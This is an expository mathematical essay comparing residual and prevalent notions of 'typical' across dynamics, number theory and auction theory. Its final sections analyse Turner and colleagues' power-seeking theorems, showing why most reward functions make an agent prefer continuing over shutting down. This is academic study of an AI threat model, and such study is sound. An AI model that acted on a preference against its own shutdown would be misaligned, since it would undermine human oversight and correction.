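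Some prevalence proofs need a probe with more than one dimension. Almost every continuous function on [0, 1] is nowhere differentiable, but no one-dimensional probe can prove it. If a continuous function g spans the probe, the proof fails at f(x) = −xg(x), because adding λg gives (λ − x)g(x), which is differentiable at x = λ for every λ between 0 and 1. Hunt proved the result with a two-dimensional probe, spanned by two functions whose nonzero linear combinations are all nowhere differentiable.

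### Hyperbolic periodic points

The 1992 paper's most important example for dynamics is a counterpart of one half of the Kupka–Smale theorem. For every k from 1 to infinity, almost every Cᵏ map of n-dimensional space to itself has only hyperbolic periodic points.

The case of fixed points on a line shows how the proof works. Adding a constant removes fixed points with slope 1 but may not remove those with slope −1. If f(x) = −x, every shifted map c − x has a fixed point at c/2 with slope −1. We therefore also tilt the graph, using all functions a + bx as the probe.

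Let f be any map with a continuous derivative, and fix b. A point x is a fixed point of f(x) + a + bx exactly when a = g(x), where g(x) = x − f(x) − bx. As in the proof of the Kupka–Smale theorem, Sard's theorem implies that the values of a that produce a fixed point with slope 1 have measure zero.

The slope is −1 exactly when f′(x) = −1 − b. Different values of b give disjoint sets of such points x. At most countably many disjoint sets on a line can have positive length, so for all but countably many b, the set of such points has length zero. Since g has a continuous derivative, it maps this set to another set of length zero, so the set of bad values of a again has length zero. The bad pairs (a, b) therefore have area zero, as a probe requires.

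In n dimensions, Hunt and colleagues need the set of n-by-n matrices with an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 to have measure zero. Multiplying a matrix by a positive number t multiplies its eigenvalues by t, so each ray from the zero matrix contains at most n such matrices. Integrating along rays then shows that the set has measure zero.

For points of period p, they use the polynomials of degree at most 2p − 1 as the probe. For any p distinct points and any choice of values and first derivatives at those points, some polynomial in the probe has those values and derivatives. They can therefore adjust each step of a periodic trajectory independently, so the proof needs neither Smale's induction from shorter periods to longer ones nor an openness argument. The dimension of the probe grows with p, but each period can have its own probe because a countable union of shy sets is shy.

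### The Kupka–Smale theorem on manifolds

These proofs add polynomials to maps, but addition is not defined on most manifolds. If we add two points of a sphere as vectors, the result usually lies off the sphere, so we cannot add two maps from the sphere to itself. The Kupka–Smale theorem concerns compact manifolds, so a prevalent version requires a different definition of prevalence.

The usual definition replaces added functions with families of maps that depend on finitely many parameters. Gorodetski, Hunt and Kaloshin, in *Newton interpolation polynomials, discretization method, and certain prevalent properties in dynamical systems*, call a property prevalent if, in a generic family, it holds for Lebesgue almost every value of the parameters. The family must be generic because some families might just repeat a single map that lacks the property. A good family can still contain exceptions.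 For instance, the maps x + x² + ε have a non-hyperbolic fixed point near 0 when ε = 0, but not for other small values of ε.

In *Prevalence in the space of finitely smooth maps* (1997), Kaloshin modified an earlier definition by Vladimir Arnold to define prevalence for maps between manifolds, and proved a prevalent version of Thom's transversality theorem. In the companion paper *Some prevalent properties of smooth dynamical systems* (1997), he proved that the Kupka–Smale theorem also holds on a prevalent set, so almost every diffeomorphism is Kupka–Smale in this modified sense.

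Definitions based on families can differ in what counts as a generic family. Berger (2019), in *Complexities of Differentiable Dynamical Systems*, traces the approach to Kolmogorov and gives a version in which the good families form a residual set, so it still uses a topological notion, now applied to families. A family with no parameters is a single map, so in that case the definition reduces to ordinary genericity. Kaloshin observes that the finite-dimensional analogue of Arnold's definition allows "prevalent" sets of arbitrarily small measure, whereas the analogue of his own requires full measure.

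The number of parameters matters too. Berger describes artificial sets that are typical for families with d parameters but meet every (d + 1)-dimensional surface of maps in a set of measure zero. To avoid such sets, one can require a property to be typical for every sufficiently large d.

Kaloshin and Hunt stay closer to the original definition by placing the manifold M inside a Euclidean space. They extend a diffeomorphism f of M to a map F of a surrounding tube that pulls points strongly towards M. They can then add a small random function to F. The new map preserves a slightly deformed copy of M, and its action on that copy gives a perturbed diffeomorphism of M. The random functions are power series with infinitely many random coefficients, so the transverse measure does not come from a finite-dimensional probe.

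With this definition, they proved that for almost every diffeomorphism with slightly more than one derivative, the number of points that return after n steps is at most exp(Cn^(1+δ)). Here δ can be any positive number, and C depends on δ and on the map. Exponential growth in the number of such points satisfies this bound. They also showed that the eigenvalues at points of period n are at least exp(−Cn^(1+δ)) from the unit circle, which limits how close to non-hyperbolic these points can be.

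The same bound on the number of periodic points fails under the definition that uses residual families. Berger proved that, for finitely differentiable diffeomorphisms in three or more dimensions, there is an open region of families where the growth can be arbitrarily fast. For any sequence of numbers, every map in a generic family from this region has more periodic points of period n than the nth term of the sequence, for infinitely many n. The bound therefore fails at every parameter value of such a family. Both definitions use Lebesgue measure on parameters, but a statement about "almost every diffeomorphism" can be true under one and false under the other.

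### Changes of coordinates

Even without a manifold, prevalence depends on how we add functions. Suppose we describe the states of a system by y = eˣ instead of x. Adding a constant c to a map in the old coordinate means multiplying the map by eᶜ in the new one. A random perturbation that was additive in the old coordinate is then no longer additive, so we can't directly use a measure that was transverse before the change to show prevalence afterwards. Berger says there is no reason for prevalence to be preserved under such changes.

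A linear change of coordinates maps shy sets to shy sets if it and its inverse are continuous, because we can carry the transverse measure along with the set. A continuous linear map without an inverse can map a shy set to one that is not shy. For example, the sequences in ℓ² whose first term is 0 form a shy set, but deleting that term maps them onto all of ℓ².

An invertible nonlinear map can turn a set that is not shy into a shy one. *Lipschitz Images of Haar Null Sets* (Matoušková, 2000) proves this for every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space. The proof constructs a closed set A that contains a translate of every compact set in the unit ball. No measure is transverse to A, so A is not shy. Any candidate measure gives positive measure to some small compact set, and A contains a translate of that set, so some translate of A has positive measure.

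Matoušková also constructed an invertible map of the space onto itself that changes distances by at most a fixed factor in either direction. The image of A under this map meets every line in a set of length zero, so any line through the origin shows that the image is shy. This cannot happen in n dimensions. There, a map that stretches distances by at most a factor L multiplies volumes by at most a fixed multiple of Lⁿ, so it takes sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero, but no such bound exists in infinite dimensions.

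In *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence*, Joly considers it an advantage of genericity that homeomorphisms preserve residual sets, and finds it unclear whether even diffeomorphisms preserve prevalent sets.

In practice, this dependence often doesn't matter. Kaloshin and Hunt's results hold for every way of placing M inside a Euclidean space. Joly examined proofs that properties of partial differential equations are generic, and found that he could easily adapt all of them to show prevalence as well. But a prevalence theorem on its own holds only for the addition used in its proof, and extending it to other coordinates takes a further argument.

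As with residual sets, the choice of space matters. Every function with integral 0 is an exception to the theorem about L¹, so if we study only those functions, we cannot use the theorem to determine what is typical among them.

### Negligible sets and percentages

Prevalence identifies negligible sets and sets whose complements are negligible, but it does not rank the sets in between. For example, the functions in L¹ with a positive integral form a nonempty open set, and so do those with a negative integral. Neither set is shy, so neither is prevalent. Although multiplying by −1 exchanges the two sets, prevalence does not assign each a proportion of one half.

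Hunt and colleagues briefly consider assigning numbers to some of these sets. Let S be a Borel set, and let μ range over the probability measures with compact support. For each μ, take the infimum and the supremum of μ(S + x) over all translates S + x. The lower density of S is the supremum of these infima over all μ, and the upper density is the infimum of these suprema. If the two densities are equal, their common value is the relative prevalence of S.

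This works for some sets, such as the functions whose integral has a fractional part below 1/2. If we add a constant drawn uniformly from [0, 1] to any function, the result belongs to this set with probability 1/2, so the set has relative prevalence 1/2. But the set of functions with a positive integral has lower density 0 and upper density 1, because for any measure on a compact set, we can translate the set of functions far enough in one direction to miss the compact set and far enough in the other to cover it. In L¹, every ball has relative prevalence 0 but no ball is shy, so a set with relative prevalence 0 need not be negligible.

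The same problem arises with reward functions, even though they form a finite-dimensional space. In the example with two rooms, the set of reward functions for which switching off is optimal contains arbitrarily large balls, and so does the set for which staying on is optimal. Neither set is shy or prevalent, and neither has a relative prevalence. Neither set is therefore larger than the other in terms of prevalence.

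## Where the two notions disagree

We built the residual set of length zero specifically to make the two notions disagree. Similar conflicts also arise for well-known kinds of number, for simple families of maps, and over how many periodic points a typical diffeomorphism has.

### Liouville and Diophantine numbers

An irrational number x is a Liouville number if fractions approximate it so well that, for every n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 lies within 1/qⁿ of x. An example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, and so on (the factorials) and a 0 everywhere else. If we cut it off after the kth 1, we get a fraction with denominator q = 10^(k!). The next 1 is in decimal place (k+1)!, so the error is less than 2/q^(k+1).

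The Liouville numbers form a residual set. For each n, put an open interval of radius 1/qⁿ around every fraction p/q with q at least 2. The union of these intervals is open, and it is dense because it contains all the fractions. The Liouville numbers are the irrational numbers that belong to this union for every n. Excluding the fractions leaves the set residual because there are only countably many of them.

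They also have measure zero. Between 0 and 1 there are q + 1 fractions with denominator q, so the intervals for a given n have total length at most the sum of 2(q + 1)/qⁿ over all q ≥ 2. This sum is about 0.006 for n = 10 and tends to 0 as n grows.

Diophantine numbers, such as √2, are at the other extreme, because fractions approximate them badly. A number x is Diophantine if for every ε > 0 there is a c > 0 such that x is more than c/q^(2+ε) away from every fraction p/q. The same counting argument shows that almost every number is Diophantine. For fixed ε, the numbers between 0 and 1 that fail the condition for a given c lie in intervals whose total length is at most a constant times c, and c can be as small as we like. But no Diophantine number is a Liouville number, so the Diophantine numbers are meagre even though they have full measure.

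Hunt and colleagues give an example from dynamics. The analytic map z → e^(2πiα)z + z²f(z) of the complex plane fixes 0 and rotates points very close to 0 by roughly the angle 2πα. Carl Siegel proved that if α is not a Liouville number, which is true of almost every α, a change of coordinates turns the map near 0 into an exact rotation, so points that start close enough to 0 stay close forever. Hubert Cremer had already proved that if f is a nonzero polynomial, then for a residual set of α no such change of coordinates exists. For these polynomial maps, behaving like a rotation near 0 is therefore typical in the measure sense but not in the residual sense.

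The two notions can also disagree about the starting points of a map. Under z → e^z, the trajectory is dense in the complex plane for a residual set of starting points. But for almost every starting point, the trajectory accumulates only at 0, 1, e, e^e, and so on, which form the trajectory of 0.

### Arnold's circle maps

Arnold studied the maps x → x + ω + ε sin x, where x is an angle, x and ω are between 0 and 2π, and 0 ≤ ε < 1. For ε = 0, the map rotates the circle by ω, and no periodic trajectory attracts nearby points. For positive ε, some values of ω produce a stable periodic trajectory, one that attracts nearby points.

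The easiest case is a fixed point. A point x is fixed if ω + ε sin x equals 0 or 2π, which requires ω to be within ε of 0 or 2π. If ω is strictly within that distance, there are two fixed points, and one is stable because the slope 1 + ε cos x is below 1 there. The values of ω with a stable fixed point therefore have total length 2ε. A similar calculation to second order in ε gives a stable trajectory of period two when ω is within about ε²/4 of π. Each rational rotation number (the average fraction of a full turn that the map makes per step) has one such range of ω.

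Hunt and colleagues cite this family because, for every ε with 0 < ε < 1, the values of ω with a stable periodic trajectory form an open dense set, but the measure of that set tends to 0 as ε does. With ε = 0.1, the range of ω for fixed points has length 0.2, the range for period two has length about 0.005, and the whole set covers a little over 3% of the circle. For almost every other ω, the rotation number is irrational, so every trajectory is dense in the circle by a theorem of Arnaud Denjoy.

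The disagreement is milder than for the Liouville numbers. The open dense set has positive but not full measure, so neither it nor its complement is prevalent. A stable periodic trajectory is generic but has a probability of about 3% if we draw ω uniformly.

### Infinitely many attractors

A sink is a periodic trajectory that attracts all points near it. In the 1970s Sheldon Newhouse showed that maps with infinitely many sinks are generic in certain open regions of the space of maps, the Newhouse domains mentioned earlier. In each domain, a dense set of maps have a homoclinic tangency, meaning that the stable and unstable manifolds of some saddle point touch without crossing.

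Suppose the map shrinks areas near such a saddle. A point near the tangency travels past the saddle and comes back. As Kaloshin explains, a small change to the map can make this return trip, after a change of scale, as close as we like to (x, y) → (y, y² + c), for any c between −2 and 1/4. For c = 0, that map has an attracting fixed point at the origin, so the changed map has a new sink. The sink is hyperbolic, so it survives further small changes. Since the changed map is still in the Newhouse domain, we can find another tangency nearby and create another sink. For each n, the maps with at least n sinks therefore contain an open dense set in the region, and the intersection of these sets is residual.

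Newhouse and Clark Robinson also found this behaviour in many one-parameter families of planar maps. They constructed a set of parameter values, residual in an interval, for which the map has infinitely many attractors. According to Hunt and colleagues, later work showed that this set has measure zero. That result did not rule out infinitely many attractors at other parameter values, but it suggested that a parameter chosen at random would never give them. In the 1990s Pugh and Michael Shub conjectured, roughly, that in typical families almost every parameter value gives only finitely many attractors.

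Berger disproved the conjecture with a device he called a parablender, introduced in *Generic family with robustly infinitely many sinks* (2014). Usually a tangency exists at one parameter value and disappears at once when the parameter changes, because the two curves move at different speeds. A parablender is a hyperbolic set with so many unstable curves that, at each parameter value, one of them touches a given stable curve and moves with it, so that the position of the contact and its first d derivatives with respect to the parameter all match. The curves then stay so close to tangency over a short range of parameters that a small change to the family can make them tangent over the whole range. This permits a sink throughout that range, and finitely many such ranges cover all the parameters.

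*Emergence and non-typicality of the finiteness of the attractors in many topologies* (2016) gives a version for diffeomorphisms of compact manifolds of dimension at least three. For any finite number of parameters, there is an open set of finitely differentiable families with a residual subset whose members have infinitely many sinks at every parameter value. A parameter drawn at random for any family in that subset is therefore certain to give infinitely many sinks.

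So the measure of the exceptional parameters depends on which families we consider, and Berger's result selects the families by a topological criterion. A residual set of families might be improbable, so the theorem does not show that infinitely many sinks are prevalent in any region. *Almost blenders and parablenders* (2020) moves towards a fully measure-based theory by studying properties that hold, for each family, after Lebesgue almost every perturbation from a finite-dimensional set.

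### The number of periodic points

Each notion has a theorem about the number of periodic points, and both theorems concern the same space of maps. Let M be a compact manifold of dimension at least two, and let Pₙ(f) be the number of points x in M for which fⁿ(x) = x.

- Kaloshin's theorem: let r be finite and at least 2, and let N be a Newhouse domain in the space of Cʳ diffeomorphisms of M. For every sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … of positive integers, there is a residual subset of N such that, for every f in it, the ratio Pₙ(f)/aₙ is unbounded, even if Pₙ counts only isolated points.
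- The theorem of Kaloshin and Hunt: let r be greater than 1, possibly infinite. For a prevalent set of Cʳ diffeomorphisms f of M, and for every δ > 0, there is a constant C such that Pₙ(f) ≤ exp(Cn^(1+δ)) for all n.

Let aₙ be the first integer above exp(n²), and let δ be 1/2. The first theorem implies that a generic f in N has more than exp(n²) such points for infinitely many n. The second implies that a prevalent f has at most exp(Cn^1.5), which is less than exp(n²) once n exceeds C², so no map can satisfy both conclusions. The maps with fast growth are therefore residual in N but shy, while the maps that obey the bound are prevalent but meagre in N.

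The theorems do not contradict each other, because a residual set and a prevalent set can be disjoint, as the Liouville and Diophantine numbers are. We can therefore combine two generic properties, or two prevalent ones, but there may be no point with both a given generic property and a given prevalent one.

A simple calculation shows how the difference arises. Sergey Gonchenko, Leonid Shilnikov and Dmitry Turaev found that in a Newhouse domain, an arbitrarily small change can produce a periodic point where the return map, along a certain curve, agrees with the identity to any chosen order. Another small change makes it equal to the identity on a short piece of the curve. We can then replace the identity x → x by x → x + η sin(Kx), which has a fixed point every π/K. The rth derivative of the added term is at most ηKʳ, so the change is small in the Cʳ topology if η is much smaller than 1/Kʳ,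 however large K is. The new fixed points have slopes 1 + ηK and 1 − ηK, so they are hyperbolic and survive all sufficiently small changes. Repeating the procedure with ever longer periods gives the open dense sets in Kaloshin's proof.

Suppose we add a random constant c, drawn uniformly between −s and s, to this map. The equation η sin(Kx) + c = 0 has solutions only if c lies between −η and η, so the chance that any of the new fixed points survives is η/s, which is smaller than 1/(sKʳ). If we create one batch of points for each period n, with K at least n, these chances have a finite sum because r is at least 2. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many of the batches survive, but fast growth requires infinitely many.

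This calculation covers only one way of making periodic points, whereas Kaloshin and Hunt had to control them all. They bounded how close the points come to being non-hyperbolic. If a point of period n is hyperbolic by a margin γ, and f has two derivatives, then no other point of the same period lies within a distance of γ times a factor that shrinks exponentially with n. M can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so a lower bound on γ gives an upper bound on Pₙ. In the sine example the margin is ηK, and a random perturbation is very unlikely to leave it that small.

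The choice of notion affected the answers to some well-known questions. Smale asked in 1967 whether the zeta function, a power series built from the numbers Pₙ, is generically a rational function. Kaloshin's theorem implies that for generic maps in a Newhouse domain the series does not even converge near zero. In 1978 Rufus Bowen asked whether the exponential growth rate of Pₙ generically equals the topological entropy, a measure of how complicated the trajectories are. It does not, since the entropy is always finite and the growth rate can be infinite. Kaloshin and Hunt's theorem doesn't settle Smale's question for prevalent maps, because the series converges near zero only if Pₙ grows at most exponentially, and their bound is slightly weaker than that.

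Arnold asked for a proof that the growth is at most exponential "with probability one", meaning for almost every parameter value in a residual set of families. Kaloshin and Hunt called the measure of the exceptional parameters in such families "so far an unreachable question". *Generic family displaying robustly a fast growth of the number of periodic points* (Berger, 2017) answered it for finitely differentiable maps. Its result on fast-growing families, described earlier, shows that what Arnold hoped to prove is false for these maps. Kaloshin and Hunt also proved that almost every parameter value in a "generic" family obeys their bound, but they define "generic" by a measure-theoretic criterion, whereas Berger uses residual sets.

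This dispute does not arise in dimension one. Berger credits Marco Martens, Welington de Melo and Sebastian van Strien with the theorem that, among maps with at least two derivatives, those in an open and dense set have at most exponential growth.

### Extracting the full surplus in an auction

Economists have had a similar disagreement about whether a seller can usually take all the gains from an auction, even though only the bidders know what the object is worth to them.

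Suppose two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, and each thinks the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so it is best to bid one's true value. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 if the rival's value is 1, so the expected gain is 1/3. A bidder with value 1 gains nothing. The seller adds a side payment that depends only on the rival's bid. Each bidder receives 1/3 if the rival bids 1 and pays 2/3 if the rival bids 2. On average this costs a bidder with value 1 nothing and a bidder with value 2 exactly 1/3. Bidders with either value are still willing to take part, and the seller gets the whole surplus.

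The trick works because bidders with different values have different beliefs about their rivals. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that if each bidder has a fixed finite number of types (combinations of a value and beliefs), the seller can generically extract the bidders' entire surplus. This implies that private information is usually worth nothing to those who have it, so economists began to doubt the standard theory of auction design.

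Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, dropped the fixed number of types and reached the opposite conclusion. They studied priors, the probability distributions over the bidders' types. Full extraction requires that a bidder's beliefs reveal the bidder's value. If a bidder with value 1 and a bidder with value 2 have the same beliefs, every side payment costs them the same on average, so the seller cannot take all of the second bidder's gain without driving the first away.

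Now mix two priors, with a probability of 99.9% for the first and 0.1% for the second. If beliefs fail to reveal values under the second prior, they also fail under the mixture, because the troublesome types still occur with positive probability. Along the line from a good prior to a bad one, only the good end is good. A line in that direction can serve as a probe, and the priors that allow full extraction are therefore shy. (Since probability distributions form a convex set and not a vector space, Heifetz and Neeman use a version of shyness that Anderson and Zame developed for convex sets.)

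Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, showed that the priors that allow full extraction are topologically generic in the same space. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) summarise the proof in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Models with Large Type Spaces*. Priors with finitely many types are dense, and by Crémer and McLean's result, nearly all of them allow full extraction. If a seller's scheme works for one prior, a slightly more generous version that leaves out any bidders who would lose by taking part extracts almost everything under all nearby priors. So for every ε > 0, the set of priors under which the seller can get all but ε of the expected surplus contains an open dense set. The intersection of these sets for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is residual.

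Chen and Xiong count a prior as allowing full extraction if the seller can come as close to it as desired, but this requirement being weaker than exact extraction does not explain the conflict. Heifetz and Neeman point out that if beliefs do not reveal values, the seller always falls short of full extraction by some fixed share of the surplus. So the priors in Chen and Xiong's residual set must all belong to Heifetz and Neeman's shy set.

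The shyness result is much less discouraging for a seller who would be content with 99% of the surplus. Heifetz and Neeman conjectured that, for every small ε, neither the set of priors that allow the seller to get all but ε of the surplus nor its complement is shy. Chen and Xiong's open sets confirm the first half of the conjecture, since a nonempty open set is never shy.

The topological result also depends on which priors count as close. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"*, extend it to a finer topology that also compares which types are possible. Gizatulina and Hellwig note that the argument fails in topologies where priors with finitely many types are not dense. Their own proof that full extraction is generic works for many topologies. They still agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but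 for a reason unrelated to genericity. A seller would need to know exactly how bidders' beliefs depend on their types, and sellers hardly ever do. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, model this ignorance by assuming that the seller knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type. Full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible under either notion.

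### Arguments for each notion

Residual sets are convenient for proving that something exists. Stefan Banach proved that there are continuous functions with no derivative anywhere by showing that they form a residual set. Prevalent sets are also nonempty and dense, so a proof of prevalence would also show existence. But that proof requires a suitable measure and a way of adding functions, while Baire's theorem needs only a complete metric space.

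A second argument is based on robustness, since a property that holds on an open set survives small errors in our knowledge of the system. But many residual sets contain no open set, and an open set may tolerate only tiny errors. In Arnold's family with ε = 0.1, changing ω by 0.005 may destroy a stable trajectory of period two, and most longer periods are even more fragile. If we can measure ω only to two decimal places, the measurement error may be too large for the property to survive, even though the set is open.

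The best argument for using residual sets is that whether a set is residual does not depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas a prevalent set may stop being prevalent when we describe the same system differently. But a homeomorphism can map a set of measure zero to one of positive measure, as the Cantor set showed, so a notion of size that homeomorphisms leave unchanged cannot also correspond to probability.

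Hunt and colleagues recommend prevalence for questions about likelihood, and the examples support them. A random draw has probability zero of producing a Liouville number, so it would be strange to call a map typical because its parameter is one. Kaloshin and Hunt likewise find it unnatural for the number of periodic points of a randomly chosen diffeomorphism to grow arbitrarily fast with the period.

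But no probability distribution on an infinite-dimensional, complete separable vector space gives every prevalent property probability 1, as Stinchcombe (2002) explains in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*. Every distribution on such a space puts all its weight on a countable union of compact sets. Each of these compact sets is shy, so their union is shy too. Any process that generates our functions will therefore, with probability 1, produce members of some shy set. Prevalence describes what happens when we add a suitable random perturbation to any function, so its relevance depends on whether real disturbances resemble that perturbation.

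An example from Heifetz and Neeman shows how odd the perturbations can be. For every number z, almost every probability distribution on the line, in the sense of prevalence for convex sets, gives z positive probability. This holds because we may perturb a distribution by mixing in a little of the distribution that always yields z. Yet any one distribution gives positive probability to at most countably many numbers, so almost every number has probability zero under it. In finite dimensions, Fubini's theorem rules out such a pair of statements.

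Heifetz and Neeman mistakenly say that residual sets have the same defect in this example. Their argument uses the distributions that give positive probability to every interval around z, but these include the bell curve, which gives z itself probability zero. For each n, the distributions that give z a probability of at least 1/n form a closed set, which contains no open set because we can always spread the probability at z over a short interval. The distributions that give z positive probability are the union of these sets, so they are meagre, and the two notions disagree in this example too.

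The auction result relies on the same kind of perturbation, since it mixes a prior with one under which beliefs do not reveal values. Heifetz and Neeman defend this by arguing that a seller who could hold either of two priors could also hold a mixture of them. That is plausible, but it shows only that mixtures are possible, not that sellers' actual priors arise by mixing at random.

Sometimes a conflict disappears when we look at a slightly larger set. Wang, Yao and Zhang (2021), in *Prevalent Behavior of Smooth Strongly Monotone Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which a larger starting state always leads to larger later states. Janusz Mierczyński had given an example of such a system in which an open dense set of well-behaved starting points is not prevalent. His set lies inside the set of all points whose trajectories converge to a linearly stable cycle. This larger set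 was already known to be generic, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is also prevalent.

A surprising result that holds on a residual set can also hold on a prevalent one. In 1965 David Freedman showed that for a residual set of prior beliefs about a distribution on the integers, a statistician who updates by Bayes' rule never settles on the truth. For any open set of distributions, the statistician will infinitely often be nearly certain that the truth lies in it. Parts of Freedman's proof use shy sets, so Stinchcombe hoped that the result was an artefact of the topological notion, but he found that these priors are also prevalent.

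## How the power-seeking theorems define "most reward functions"

We can't use residual or prevalent sets to determine whether more reward functions favour shutting down or continuing, because neither group of reward functions is negligible. Turner and colleagues instead take the shuffled versions of each reward function, which together form its orbit, and count how many favour each option. Thorstad calls this the Orbital Markov Model and argues that it does not establish a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to support arguments about existential risk. Tarsney looks for a more general version of the idea in decision theory.

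### Options as visit distributions

The earlier two-room environment can illustrate the theorems. The agent can shut down by going to Off, or continue through the hall to room A or room B. It stays forever in whichever of these three states it reaches. The states now have rewards 3, 2 and 1, in some order.

A visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that shuts down spends 1 unit at the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units in Off. A policy that goes to A spends 1 unit at the start, 0.9 in the hall and 8.1 in A. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. In general, a policy that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … has the visit distribution

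e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where e(s) is the vector with a 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. If the transitions involve chance, we take the expected value of this sum.

We find a policy's value by multiplying the time spent in each state by the reward there and adding up the results. If Off has reward 3, shutting down has value 9 × 3 = 27, as before. The visit distributions depend only on the environment, so we can list them once and then vary the rewards. Turner and colleagues treat the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. The agent has three options at the start, two in the hall and one in Off.

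The theorems can ignore options that no reward function makes strictly best. Turner and colleagues call these options dominated. Suppose a door connected rooms A and B, so that the agent could walk back and forth between them. Doing so would never be better than going to the better room and staying there.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take a probability distribution D over reward functions and average the best value that the agent can obtain from a state:

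POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts POWER on the same scale as the reward of a single state. Without it, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

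Suppose D draws the reward of each state independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. An agent in Off must stay there, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent in the hall can choose the better room, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. At the start, POWER tends to the average of the largest of three draws, 3/4, as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Under this D, continuing therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down.

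If two states lead to each other in one step and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, can therefore gain or lose much POWER in one step only if that step is hard to reverse, such as shutting down.

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which can be unrealistic. Under some policy, you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give this example and propose a variant of POWER that uses only the policies the agent knows how to find.

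A more serious difficulty is that POWER depends on D. If D always gives Off a reward of 1 and every other state 0, no state has more POWER than Off. The probability that an action is optimal also depends on D. A theorem about one D would therefore matter only to people who accept that D as a description of the agent's possible goals. Turner and colleagues compared each D with its relabelled versions, which gave them a result that covers every D.

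### Orbits and the "most" inequality

A permutation φ of the states changes which state gets which reward. If we write the rewards in the order Off, A, B, swapping Off and A turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1). The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations produce from it. The orbit of (3, 2, 1) has six members, and the last column below shows what an agent does under each if it maximises its long-run average reward. The extra step through the hall does not affect that average.

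| Off | A | B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | continue |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | continue |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | continue |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | continue |

Continuing is again optimal in four of the six cases. The 2021 definition permutes the rewards of all five states, including the zeros at the start and in the hall, so the full orbit has 60 members. Continuing is optimal in 40 of them and shutting down in the other 20. The ratio is the same, so we can permute only the rewards of the three end states.

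With n states, an orbit has at most n! members, and it has fewer if some rewards are equal. For example, the orbit of (1, 0, 0) has three members, and that of (1, 1, 1) has one. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide up the space of reward functions without requiring a measure or a topology on it.

A distribution D over reward functions also has an orbit. To relabel D by φ, we draw a reward function from D and permute its rewards by φ. The orbit of D consists of all the distributions we can obtain this way. A single reward function R is the special case in which D always produces R.

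The definition of "most" compares two numbers that depend on D, say f(D) and g(D). For instance, f(D) could be the probability that continuing is optimal, and g(D) the probability that shutting down is. Turner and colleagues say that f is at least as large as g for most distributions if every D satisfies

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) > g(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) < g(D′)}

where # stands for the number of members. This is what we have called an orbit majority.

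The inequality has to hold in every orbit, which makes the claim stronger than a statement about the space of reward functions as a whole. Within an orbit, however, it is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because an even split satisfies it and ties count for neither side. In the orbit of (1, 1, 0), continuing is strictly better only when Off gets the 0. In the other two cases, Off and one of the rooms tie for the highest reward, so the count is one to zero with two ties. For a constant reward function, there are only ties. In general, we can conclude only that continuing is strictly better or tied for at least half of every orbit.

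The theorems usually have a second part, which is the negation of the claim that the reverse inequality holds for most distributions. This rules out the possibility that the two options are tied in every orbit. It does not imply a strict majority in every orbit, since one orbit with a strict majority is enough to refute the claim.

### Why swapping two states is enough

Suppose a reward function R makes Off strictly better than both rooms. Swapping the rewards of Off and A puts the highest reward in A, so continuing becomes optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit that favours shutting down has its own partner that favours continuing. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favour continuing as favour shutting down.

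In the table, this swap pairs (3, 2, 1) with (2, 3, 1), and (3, 1, 2) with (1, 3, 2). The last two rows are left over, and both favour continuing. The argument does not work in the other direction. The same swap turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 1, 3), which still favours continuing because the highest reward stays in B. No single permutation can turn all four reward functions that favour continuing into ones that favour shutting down, because only two favour shutting down.

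For distributions the argument takes one more step. Let off(D) be the probability under D that shutting down is optimal, and on(D) the probability that continuing is. Whenever Off is best under R, A is best after the swap φ, so off(D) is at most on(φD). This is true of every distribution, including φD. Suppose now that D favours shutting down, so that on(D) < off(D). Then

off(φD) ≤ on(φφD) = on(D) < off(D) ≤ on(φD)

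so φD favours continuing. The equality holds because doing the swap twice restores the original labels. A permutation with this property is called an involution. It exchanges some pairs of states and leaves the others where they are, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues require one.

### Conditions on the environment

The theorems' main condition is that one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that some involution maps every option in the second set to an option in the first. This formalizes the idea that one choice leaves the agent with at least as many possibilities as another.

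Proposition 6.9 is the result that holds for every discount rate. Suppose two actions a and b are available in a state s, and the options after a contain a copy of the options after b.

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions with bounded rewards.
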